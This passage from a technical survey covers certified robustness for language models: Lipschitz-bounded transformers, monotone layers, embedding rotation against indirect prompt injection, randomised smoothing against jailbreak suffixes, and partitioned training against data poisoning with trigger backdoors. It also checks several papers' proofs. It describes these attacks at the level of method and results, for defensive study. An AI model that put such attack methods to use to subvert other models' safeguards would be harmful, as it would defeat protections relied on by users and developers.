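$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The string is known in advance, so a verifier can feed in its tokens and bound each factor without considering other answers. If it proves that each of ten factors is at most 0.1, the string's probability is at most $10^{-10}$. If the bounds are so loose that each factor could be 0.96, the limit is 66%, which is useless. The proof also covers the string only at the start of an answer. Proving that a password never appears anywhere would require accounting for all the text the model might write before it.

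Harmfulness is much harder to express, because no list contains every harmful answer and no fixed combination of logits measures harm. The same token can belong to a dangerous instruction or to a warning against it. A developer could use a second network as the judge and try to bound its score, but the proof would be only as reliable as the judge, and it would have to cover both networks and every choice of token between them.

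## Architectures that limit how much a transformer's output can change

A developer can build a network so that a small change to any input can cause only a small change in the output. Certifying a prediction then takes a single run of the model. Interval and linear bounds instead require propagating each text's perturbation set through a finished network.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certificate

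Suppose the leading logit is ahead of every other logit by $m$, and no logit changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the leading logit falls by at most $Kr$ and any other rises by at most $Kr$. The lead is still at least $m-2Kr$, so the answer stays the same as long as

$$r<\frac{m}{2K}.$$

With a lead of $m=3$ and $K=1$, the certified radius is 1.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger radius, $m/(\sqrt2K)$, for networks in which $K$ limits the Euclidean length of the change in all the logits together. Two logits then cannot both change by the full amount, so the radius in the example rises to about 2.1. Both certificates guarantee that the answer stays the same within the radius, but not that it is correct.

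Multiplying every logit by ten makes the lead ten times as large, but it also multiplies $K$ by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Developers therefore usually fix $K$ at 1 and train the network to increase its lead $m$. One common loss is $\max(0,\sqrt2K\epsilon-m)$, which reaches zero once a correctly classified example is certified to the desired radius $\epsilon$.

To find $K$ for a whole network, one can multiply the bounds of its layers. If one layer at most doubles the distance between two inputs and the next at most triples it, together they increase it at most sixfold:

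$$K\le K_1K_2\cdots K_n.$$

For a linear layer, $K_i$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Twelve layers that can each double a distance have a combined bound of 4,096. The true figure may be far lower, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so any number of them in a row has a bound of exactly 1.

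Ordinary training does not keep matrices orthogonal. A developer can add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Methods that keep them exactly orthogonal either compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or use an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

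Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows with the size of its inputs. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and a text consists of the tokens 0, $R$ and $-R$. The first token gives all three the same score, so its output is their average, 0. If an attacker changes the first token to a small number $\delta$, the scores become $\delta^2$, $\delta R$ and $-\delta R$. The weights shift towards $R$, and the output becomes approximately

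$$\frac{1+2R^2}{3}\,\delta.$$

For $R=10$ the output moves 67 times as far as the input, and for $R=100$ it moves 6,667 times as far, so no single $K$ is large enough for every $R$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound. It also introduces a version with a finite bound, which scores two tokens by the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. But Brau and colleagues note that this bound gets worse as the text gets longer.

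*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing global bound matters little in practice. A model has finitely many possible inputs, so the size of their embeddings is limited, and a bound exists within that range. But this bound may be too large to certify anything. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside most transformers, keeps them from growing, but it becomes extremely sensitive to small changes when all the entries of a vector are nearly equal. *BlockCert* (2025), which tries to certify simplified copies of a transformer's parts, has to assume a bound of 1 for each part because it cannot prove a bound for real models.

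### Training a transformer with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer so that every operation has a finite Lipschitz bound, and controlled the bound throughout training.

They started with the residual connections. An ordinary residual connection computes $x+f(x)$, which can double a distance even if $f$ has a bound of 1. Their model has $N=24$ of these connections, so the total could reach $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. They replaced the sum with a weighted average,

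$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,f(x),$$

which has a bound of 1 whenever $f$ does.

In attention, they divided the scores by the number of entries in a query, $d$, instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, and multiplied the output by one third. If $\|q\|$, $\|k\|$ and $\|v\|$ are the largest sizes of the queries, keys and values, the attention step itself then has the bound

$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big).$$

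The factor of one third accounts for queries, keys and values all depending on the same input. The bound is 1 as long as the root mean square of each vector's entries is at most 1, so the researchers also had to limit the size of the activations. They capped the embeddings at this same size and removed layer normalisation.

After every update, they also limited the singular values of each weight matrix to a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$. One method, spectral normalisation, divides the matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. Another, the spectral soft cap, changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $\tau=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$ and then changes $\tau$ to $\tau+\alpha\tau^3$. With a suitable $\alpha$, this lowers the large values and barely affects the small ones. The soft cap needs only matrix multiplications, so it is much faster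 than computing the singular values.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also mattered. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, there is no fixed limit on how much an update can raise the largest singular value. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so an update can raise the largest singular value of a matrix by at most the learning rate $\eta$. The developer therefore knows how strongly to shrink the matrix afterwards. For example, weight decay multiplies the matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step. If the largest singular value is $w$, it is at most

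$$w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$$

after the next step. This is no larger than $w$ once $w$ reaches $1/\lambda$, so a matrix that starts below this limit stays below it. In tests on image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

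| Limit on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 8, with the soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the standard one. Its average loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the standard model. The last model matches the standard one, but it needed four times as much training text and its bound is extremely large.

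The bound grows so quickly because the limits on the activations grow too. With singular values of up to 16, a feed-forward part can make a vector up to $16\times16/1.1289\approx227$ times as large, where 1.1289 is a correction for the activation function. The weighted average in the residual connection reduces the growth in the limit on the vector's size to a factor of about ten. Ten feed-forward parts therefore raise the limit to about $10^{10}$. The attention bound multiplies two such limits, so the next attention layer alone can contribute a factor of around $10^{20}$.

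These bounds certify very little. The bound of 10 applies to the root mean square of the changes in all the logits, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single logit can change by up to $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$ times that amount. If the leading token is ten times as likely as the runner-up, its logit is $\ln 10\approx2.3$ higher, and the certified radius is $2.3/(20\times224)\approx0.0005$. Even if the bound applied to each logit separately, the radius would be only $2.3/20\approx0.12$, which would rarely reach another token because the embeddings in this model all have size 1 and two unrelated ones are about 1.4 apart. For the model that matches the standard one, the radius is about $10^{-264}$ even under that assumption. Adding such a small change to an embedding of size 1 would have no effect after rounding, so the certificate covers only the original text.

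Newhouse and colleagues point out that their model operates far from the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, about a thousandth of the standard model's, while the calculated limit allows far larger values. This is good evidence that the bound is loose on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that the model is robust, because an attacker would search for unusual text, and a network with small activations can still respond sharply to a small change in its input. A proof based on the activations that can occur might give a much smaller bound.

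The direct tests of robustness used only small image classifiers. Two networks, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619, each classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

A low bound harms the performance of small language models less. A transformer with three layers and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the next characters in Shakespeare's works. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard model, although the standard model used AdamW and may have been poorly tuned. For now, these methods may be more useful for stabilizing training. The modified 145-million-parameter model trained stably with limits on its weights but failed to train without them. Brau and colleagues likewise consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification, and know of none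 with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

The low accuracy of the model with a bound of 10 could mean that such architectures cannot represent useful functions. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that a transformer can have a strict bound and still represent a broad class of functions. For a token $x$ and the tokens $y_j$ in its context, their attention layer computes

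$$x-\eta\sum_j w_jAy_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{x\cdot Ay_j}}{\sum_k e^{x\cdot Ay_k}}.$$

This is one step of gradient descent on the convex function $\log\sum_j e^{x\cdot Ay_j}$. In one dimension, the step has slope $1-\eta c$, where $c$ is the function's curvature and lies between 0 and the largest value of $\|Ay_j\|^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that largest value, the slope stays between −1 and 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two values of $x$. The same argument works in more dimensions.

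The researchers also show that when the context changes, the output changes by at most some constant $C$ times the distance between the two contexts, which is how far the tokens have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Their main theorem is that these transformers can approximate, as closely as desired, any function with the same two limits, for inputs in a bounded region and contexts of any length.

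Such a theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also covers only functions that already change slowly, and language often requires abrupt changes. Replacing one token in a context of 1,000 moves the context by only a thousandth of the distance between the two tokens, so with a small $C$ the output would barely change. This is desirable for a typo, but the output has to change a lot when someone inserts "not". Some of the accuracy that Newhouse and colleagues lost may therefore be unavoidable for any architecture with a small bound, because the task requires abrupt changes.

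### Certified image models without attention

Lipschitz networks have scaled much better on images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one and two billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1.

LipNeXt combines information from different parts of an image without attention. Each layer shifts a fixed share of the numbers at every position one step left, right, up or down. This only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the distance between any two images. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the numbers at each position, so that different features move in different layers. The researchers proved that shifts, possibly with a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve every distance, if the image wraps around at its edges. For the nonlinear step, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some entries, which cannot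 increase the distance.

Since every layer has a bound of exactly 1, adding layers does not loosen the certificates. On a set of photographs in 400 classes, networks of the same width had a certified accuracy of 26.2% with 32 layers and 26.8% with 128.

These are the results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, and the researchers trained a separate network for each radius:

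| Network | Accuracy, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.14 | Accuracy, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Lipschitz network, 51 million parameters | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 0.14 is small. Within it, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range, or many values by much less. Doubling the number of parameters added only about one point of certified accuracy. Still, these networks are far larger than any language model with useful certificates, and they show that a network with billions of parameters can satisfy a strict bound.

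It is less clear that shifts could replace attention in a language model. Shifts move information by a fixed distance, while attention can move it between positions that depend on the content, for example from a name to a pronoun many sentences later. This dependence on content comes from the product of queries and keys, which also makes attention hard to bound.

### Counting character edits

Distance between embeddings is an awkward measure of edits such as insertions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* instead defines a Lipschitz bound per edit. If inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the top answer's lead over the runner-up by at most $G$, a lead of $m$ certifies the answer for $m/G$ edits, rounded down.

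The method, called LipsLev, also needs a distance between the sequences of vectors inside the network, which may have different lengths. It pairs up the vectors of two sequences in the cheapest way, adding the distance between the vectors in each pair and the full length of any vector left over. In a convolutional layer, each output combines $q$ neighbouring vectors, using a separate matrix $M_i$ for each position. A changed vector affects up to $q$ outputs, once through each matrix, so the layer has the bound

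$$\|M_1\|+\|M_2\|+\dots+\|M_q\|.$$

The network divides the output of each layer by the layer's bound, so that the whole network has a bound of at most 1.

A classifier with one convolutional layer correctly sorted 74.8% of unaltered news articles by topic. LipsLev certified 38.8% of all articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. When the researchers checked every version with one edit, up to 85,686 per article, they found that the classifier was robust on 62.1%. LipsLev therefore missed over a third of the robust articles, but each certificate took about a hundredth of a second, while the full check took 29 seconds. An adapted form of interval bound propagation took longer than the full check and certified only 29.1%.

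The best classifier had certificates against a one-character edit for only 18.7% of film-review sentences. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

Building the bound into the network worked better than adding it to the training loss. When the researchers penalised a high bound while training on the film-review sentences, the resulting classifiers either had almost no certificates or did little better than giving every sentence the same label.

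Extending LipsLev to transformers would require bounds for both attention and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A single typo can change how the tokeniser splits a word, replacing one token with several others.

### Monotone feed-forward layers

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, restrict the direction of a change instead of its size. A layer is monotone if raising some of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. They argue that stronger evidence should never weaken a conclusion inside the model, and that a safety instruction should never make the model's internal representation less restrictive.

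Nonnegative weights are enough to make a feed-forward network monotone, and the proof is short. Suppose every entry of $x'$ is at least as large as the same entry of $x$. If all the weights in $W$ are nonnegative, then $W(x'-x)$ has no negative entries, so

$$Wx+b\le Wx'+b.$$

An activation function that never decreases keeps this order, and so does every further layer of the same kind. Cooper and colleagues keep the weights positive during training by computing each one as $\log(1+e^v)$ from an unrestricted parameter $v$.

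They apply this restriction along chosen directions that are supposed to represent aspects of meaning. If the rows of a matrix $A$ contain these directions, $g$ is a monotone network and $A^\dagger$ satisfies $AA^\dagger=I$, the feed-forward part computes

$$F(h)=h+A^\dagger g(Ah),\qquad\text{so}\qquad AF(h)=Ah+g(Ah).$$

Both terms on the right rise or stay the same when $Ah$ rises, so strengthening one of the chosen features cannot weaken another.

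The researchers tested this on T5-small, a transformer with 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarise news articles. HotFlip replaced up to five tokens in each of 100 articles. The attack succeeded on 69% of articles against the original T5-small, 63% against the model with ordinary training on the task, and 19% against the model with monotone layers. The last two figures are the fair comparison because both models received the extra training. Summary quality, measured by overlap with a reference summary, fell slightly from 25.0 to 24.2.

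The paper first defines success as a drop of more than 10% in the summary score, and later as a rise of more than 10% in the loss. The reported figures fit the later definition, so they do not directly show how much worse the summaries became.

The attack may also have become weaker. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacements, and Cooper and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that monotone layers can reduce those gradients. HotFlip may therefore have missed replacements that would still cause damage. The researchers also tried placing a fixed string of tokens before every article, but this raised the loss by less than 1% for all three models, so this test is not very informative. They also describe monotone models as more robust to jailbreaks, but they tested only summarisation.

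The whole model is not guaranteed to be monotone, because attention and normalisation remain unrestricted and can reverse the order that the feed-forward layers preserve. Monotonicity also does not limit the size of a change, since the function $f(x)=1000x$ is monotone. If a network were monotone from its embeddings to its logits, interval bounds on each logit would be exact, because the lowest and highest values would occur at two opposite corners of the input box. However, a word like "not" would then be unable to lower a logit in some sentences and raise it in others, which is why Cooper and colleagues left attention unrestricted.

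### Marking data inside the embeddings

Indirect prompt injection works partly because a token has the same embedding in a user's request as in an email that the model is asked to summarise. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives tokens in data, such as the email, different embeddings from tokens in instructions. It divides each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$, which rotates the embedding by 90 degrees. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so data tokens keep the same relations to one another and the model can reuse much of what it has already learned. The method adds no parameters.

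The application that runs the model determines which text counts as data. If an attacker puts a fake end-of-data marker in an email, the application still rotates the email's embeddings.

Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without any attacks. The comparison models had the same training but used special tokens and an explanation in the prompt to mark the data. On BIPIA, a benchmark of hidden instructions, the average attack success rate was 4.9% for attacks in text, compared with 14.7% for the comparison models, and 8.8% for attacks in code, compared with 15.3%. On two tests from another benchmark, StruQ, the averages were 28.1% compared with 45.6%, and 36% compared with 45%. The models were about as useful overall as the comparison models.

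The effect varied between models. On the first StruQ test, the success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. On the second test, Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

Another experiment supports the idea that the rotation causes the improvement. When the researchers gave a hidden instruction ordinary embeddings but kept the rest of the data rotated, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often.

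ASIDE guarantees that the data carry a mark, but the model still has to learn from examples what the mark means. ASIDE does not limit how much marked text can affect the output. A strict limit would be hard to choose, because the model has to use an email's content to summarise it. These results come from single requests, and an attacker has more opportunities when an assistant reads many documents over a long conversation.

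## Guarantees by majority vote over altered inputs or split training data

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text. The proof of its guarantee depends only on how the text is altered and how clearly one answer wins. Because it requires no analysis of the model's layers, the method works for BERT, for which interval bounds are too loose, and for much larger models. A similar vote among many models, each trained on a separate part of the data, protects against tampered training data.

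### Deleting most of the text at random

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) derives a certificate for images when an attacker can change a few pixels. The same argument works for text. Suppose a text has $N$ tokens, an attacker replaces $R$ of them, and each copy of the text keeps $k$ tokens at random and hides the rest.

Now choose the same $k$ positions in the original text and the attacked one. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible choices, and $\binom{N-R}{k}$ of them avoid every hostile token. In those cases the two copies are identical, so the model gives the same answer to both. The answers can differ only if at least one hostile token remains, which has the probability

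$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{N-R}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The attack therefore cannot change the probability of any answer by more than $\Delta$. At worst, the leading answer loses $\Delta$ and the runner-up gains $\Delta$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their probabilities on the original text, the result of the vote is safe when

$$p_A-p_B>2\Delta.$$

For a text of 50 tokens, of which each copy keeps five, the requirements are:

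| Hostile tokens | $\Delta$ | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

A lead cannot exceed 1, so no model can be certified against seven adversarial tokens at this setting. Keeping a single token per copy would raise the limit to 24, but the model would have to classify the text from one token at a time.

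The argument holds for any model, but the certificate is useful only if the model can classify the altered copies. An ordinary classifier is not trained on texts with 90% of the tokens missing. If its answers to them are close to random, no answer leads by much. Developers therefore train the model on copies altered in the same way. Levine and Feizi did this for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. When each copy kept five pixels, the vote was right on about 32% of images. When each copy kept 45, it was right on about 97%, and more than half of the images had a certificate against any change to eight pixels.

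There are 2.1 million ways to keep five tokens out of 50, too many to try for every text. The system samples some of them and computes a lower limit on the lead, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. This often takes thousands of runs per text, and *CluCERT* (2025) identifies the amount of computation as a weakness of earlier smoothing methods for language models.

### Random synonyms and random noise

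If the attacker can only swap words for synonyms, deletion discards more information than necessary. *SAFER* instead replaces every word in a copy with a random word from a set of up to 100 related words. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the new word has its own set, but the two sets overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its set that word $i$ has in common with any permitted synonym. The certificate has the same form as before, with

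$$\Delta=1-\prod_i q_i,$$

where the product runs over the swapped words. If an attacker swaps three words and each overlap is 95%, $\Delta$ is 0.14 and the lead must exceed 0.29.

Many sets overlap completely. The method groups each word with its synonyms, their synonyms and so on. If a group has no more than 100 words, all its words have the same set, so swapping one for another does not affect the vote. The method can therefore certify reviews in which an attacker may change every word.

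With BERT, voting gave a correct and certified answer for 87.4% of film reviews. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, so voting lowered accuracy by at most about four points. Each review took 5,000 runs, and with that many samples the measured lead has to exceed the required one by about 0.05 for 99% confidence. On Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels, a smoothed CNN had certificates for only 24.9%, but that was still more than the 14.0% from training on interval bounds.

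The size of the sets controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. These are the results for a CNN on film reviews:

| Words per set | Unaltered text | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The method does worse with a more permissive synonym list. Certified accuracy on film reviews was 69.2% when Zhao and colleagues used the list from Jia and colleagues, in which chains of synonyms connect many words with unrelated meanings. They also report that making the model robust lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

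Their own method avoids random words. It adds normally distributed noise to the output of the small CNN in front of BERT. Suppose interval bounds show that no permitted swap can move this output by more than a distance $r$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading answer wins a share $p_A$ of the votes, the answer is safe when

$$r\le\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$ and 99% of the votes, the swaps may move the output by up to 2.3. Training reduces $r$ and increases the lead at the same time.

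On Yelp reviews, this method reached 90.6% certified accuracy, compared with 80.6% for *SAFER* and 83.8% for a CNN trained on interval bounds. An attack lowered accuracy only to 91.7%, so the certificates missed very few robust reviews. Certified accuracy changed by only 0.3 points as the noise level $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 4, because the CNN learned to adjust its outputs to the noise.

Zhao and colleagues call this a causal intervention because they see the noise as removing the influence of features an attacker can manipulate, such as writing style. The certificate doesn't depend on that interpretation, but it covers only the listed word swaps. When they combined swaps with changes to sentence structure, accuracy on Yelp fell to 80.7%.

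### Voting on requests to a chat model

Long answers rarely match word for word, so a vote needs a small number of possible outcomes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe two ways to do this. The system can vote on whether a request is harmful, or it can generate many answers and have a judge label each one safe or unsafe. They consider certificates for generated answers hard to achieve in practice and focus on detectors for harmful requests.

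SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind, changes random characters in the prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attack success rates instead decline gradually, and proposes a certificate that allows for this. However, the new certificate relies on measurements of known attacks, so a new kind of attack could violate it.

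Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, returned to random deletion, which needs no such assumption. Their system keeps the developer's instructions and the chat formatting intact and hides a random share of the user's tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Because chat models handle prompts with missing tokens badly, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. This noise-augmented alignment tuning hides a different share of the tokens each time and trains the model to still give the correct safety label or refusal.

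With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of a suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The reported accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the original model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. It is unclear what these accuracy figures measure, because the paper labels them MMLU scores but also lists an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting.

Cheng and colleagues also claim certificates against an average of 14.6 changed tokens. Let $\rho=1-\Delta$ be the probability that a copy contains no hostile token. Their theorem requires a lead of more than $1-2\rho$, but the threshold derived above is $2\Delta=2-2\rho$. They reach the stricter condition at the end of their proof, then state the weaker one as if it were the same.

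A three-token prompt shows that the weaker printed condition is wrong. Each copy keeps one token. Two of the tokens make the model refuse and the third makes it comply, so refusal wins by two votes to one, a lead of 1/3. For one hostile token, $\rho$ is 2/3 and the printed condition requires a lead above −1/3, so the prompt gets a certificate. But an attacker can replace one of the refusal tokens with one that makes the model comply, and compliance then wins by two votes to one. The correct condition requires a lead above 2/3, so the prompt would not get a certificate.

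The error removes the guarantee at the settings the researchers favour. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single hostile token appears in 70% of copies, and the lead would have to exceed 1.4. If each copy keeps half, the lead would have to exceed 1. A lead cannot exceed 1, so these systems cannot certify a prompt against even one changed token, although the paper reports average radii of 14.6 and 18.4. If each copy keeps 30%, the system can certify a prompt against at most one changed token, while the paper reports an average radius of 22.5.

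Some of these numbers cannot be obtained even from the condition as printed. The researchers used 100,000 votes per prompt and 99.9% confidence. If all the votes agreed and each copy kept 70% of the tokens, their formula would allow at most seven changed tokens. The proof also compares prompts of the same length, whereas a suffix attack makes the prompt longer.

The drop in attack success does not depend on the formula, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because random changes make it hard for an attack program to identify which edits help. Chen and colleagues attacked three chat models with suffixes of 20 tokens. Most of the defences without randomness failed almost completely, while those with randomness appeared to resist on 62% to 88% of prompts. The researchers doubt that the models were that robust, since 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless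 to a detector. The attack probably missed many suffixes that would have worked.

Valid certificates for chat models cover far fewer changes. When Chen and colleagues replaced tokens at random and used GPT-4o as the detector, the average certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 8B reached an average of 6.41 tokens, but only when the attacker was confined to a padded region of the prompt.

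They also derived a certificate for hiding each token independently with probability $\beta$. If a share $p_A$ of the copies looks harmful before the attack, the share after $d$ changed tokens is at least

$$p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

No method can prove a higher limit from $p_A$ alone, because some model with the same $p_A$ would perform exactly as badly as the bound allows. A developer can still certify more changed tokens by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a request. With $\beta=0.9$ and a unanimous vote, the certificate covers up to six changed tokens at a 50% threshold and up to 15 at a 20% threshold. The lower threshold will usually also flag more harmless requests.

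### Splitting the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to alter any prompt. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, adapted random deletion to this threat:

1. Assign every training example to one of $S$ parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the $S$ models vote on each new input.

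Adding or removing one example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up. If they have $V_1$ and $V_2$ votes, the result is safe against $r$ additions or removals when

$$V_1-V_2>2r.$$

Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. This certificate is exact because every model's vote can be counted without sampling. However, training must be repeatable, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random seeds.

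The certificate cannot cover more than $S/2$ changes, and a larger $S$ leaves each model with less data. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models voting together classified 95.9% of images correctly, and half of the images had certificates against at least 448 changes. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, 50 models reached 70.2% accuracy and a median certificate of nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median to five. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence could do better by more than a constant factor if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

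*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to generated text, with two distinct guarantees. Stability means that tampering cannot change any token of an answer, while validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer. In instructions for a chemistry experiment, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could matter, so a user would want stability. In advice on cleaning a kitchen, validity is enough, because the exact wording is unimportant as long as the model never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

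For stability, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next one. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens, because a single changed token can alter everything after it. For validity, the developer feeds the models the harmful answer one token at a time and checks how many votes an attacker would have to change for the next harmful token to win.

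Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for "Sorry", eight for "I" and none for "Sure". An attacker can produce a tie between "Sorry" and "I" by changing two votes, but must change seven for "Sure" to tie for the most votes.

Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained three small chat models on each. The last four columns give the average number of certified tokens at the start of an answer:

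| Model | First token stable, 1 change | First token stable, 9 changes | Stable tokens, 1 change | Stable tokens, 9 changes | Valid tokens, 1 change | Valid tokens, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

A larger experiment split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models' majority vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median validity certificate covered 249 changes to the training data, or 0.5% of the examples.

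The validity figures may be too high, because the published formula counts all the votes the harmful token would have after the attack, including those it had from the start. If 11 models vote for a safe token and nine for a harmful one, changing two votes lets the harmful token win, but the formula gives 10. Unless the program subtracted the harmful token's original votes, its results are not valid certificates. A true median of 249 would require nearly all 500 models to agree in at least half of the tests. This would be surprising for models that each learned from 100 examples and whose combined vote was wrong a third of the time. The stability figures use the older rule and do not have this problem.

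The number of changes to the training data matters more than the percentage changed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs about the same number of malicious documents regardless of the dataset's size. A larger dataset can still help the defender indirectly, by providing enough data to train more models.

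The main drawback is slow inference. On a single graphics processor, getting an answer from all 500 models took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote up to 5.9 times faster, since the models could share the earlier layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. Voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens cuts the computation for a validity check to about a fifth.

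Voting also helped against an attack far beyond what the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker tampered with 10% of the preference data so that a trigger question would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For OLMo, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with a vote among 20. Part of this drop may be due to shorter training rather than voting, since each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

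The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models in a vote start from the same pre-trained model, so an attacker who tampered with its pre-training data could change every vote at once.

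## Safety constraints in the training objective, with statistical tests

The certificates from voting cover attacks that change a limited number of tokens or training examples. Developers may also want to limit how much harm a model does on typical prompts. They can write this limit into the training objective and then check the trained model on new prompts with a statistical test.

### Penalties and constraints

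Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the average reward, a score for how helpful the model's answers are, and let $J_C(\theta)$ be the average cost, a score for how harmful they are. The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty and maximise

$$J_R(\theta)-\nu J_C(\theta).$$

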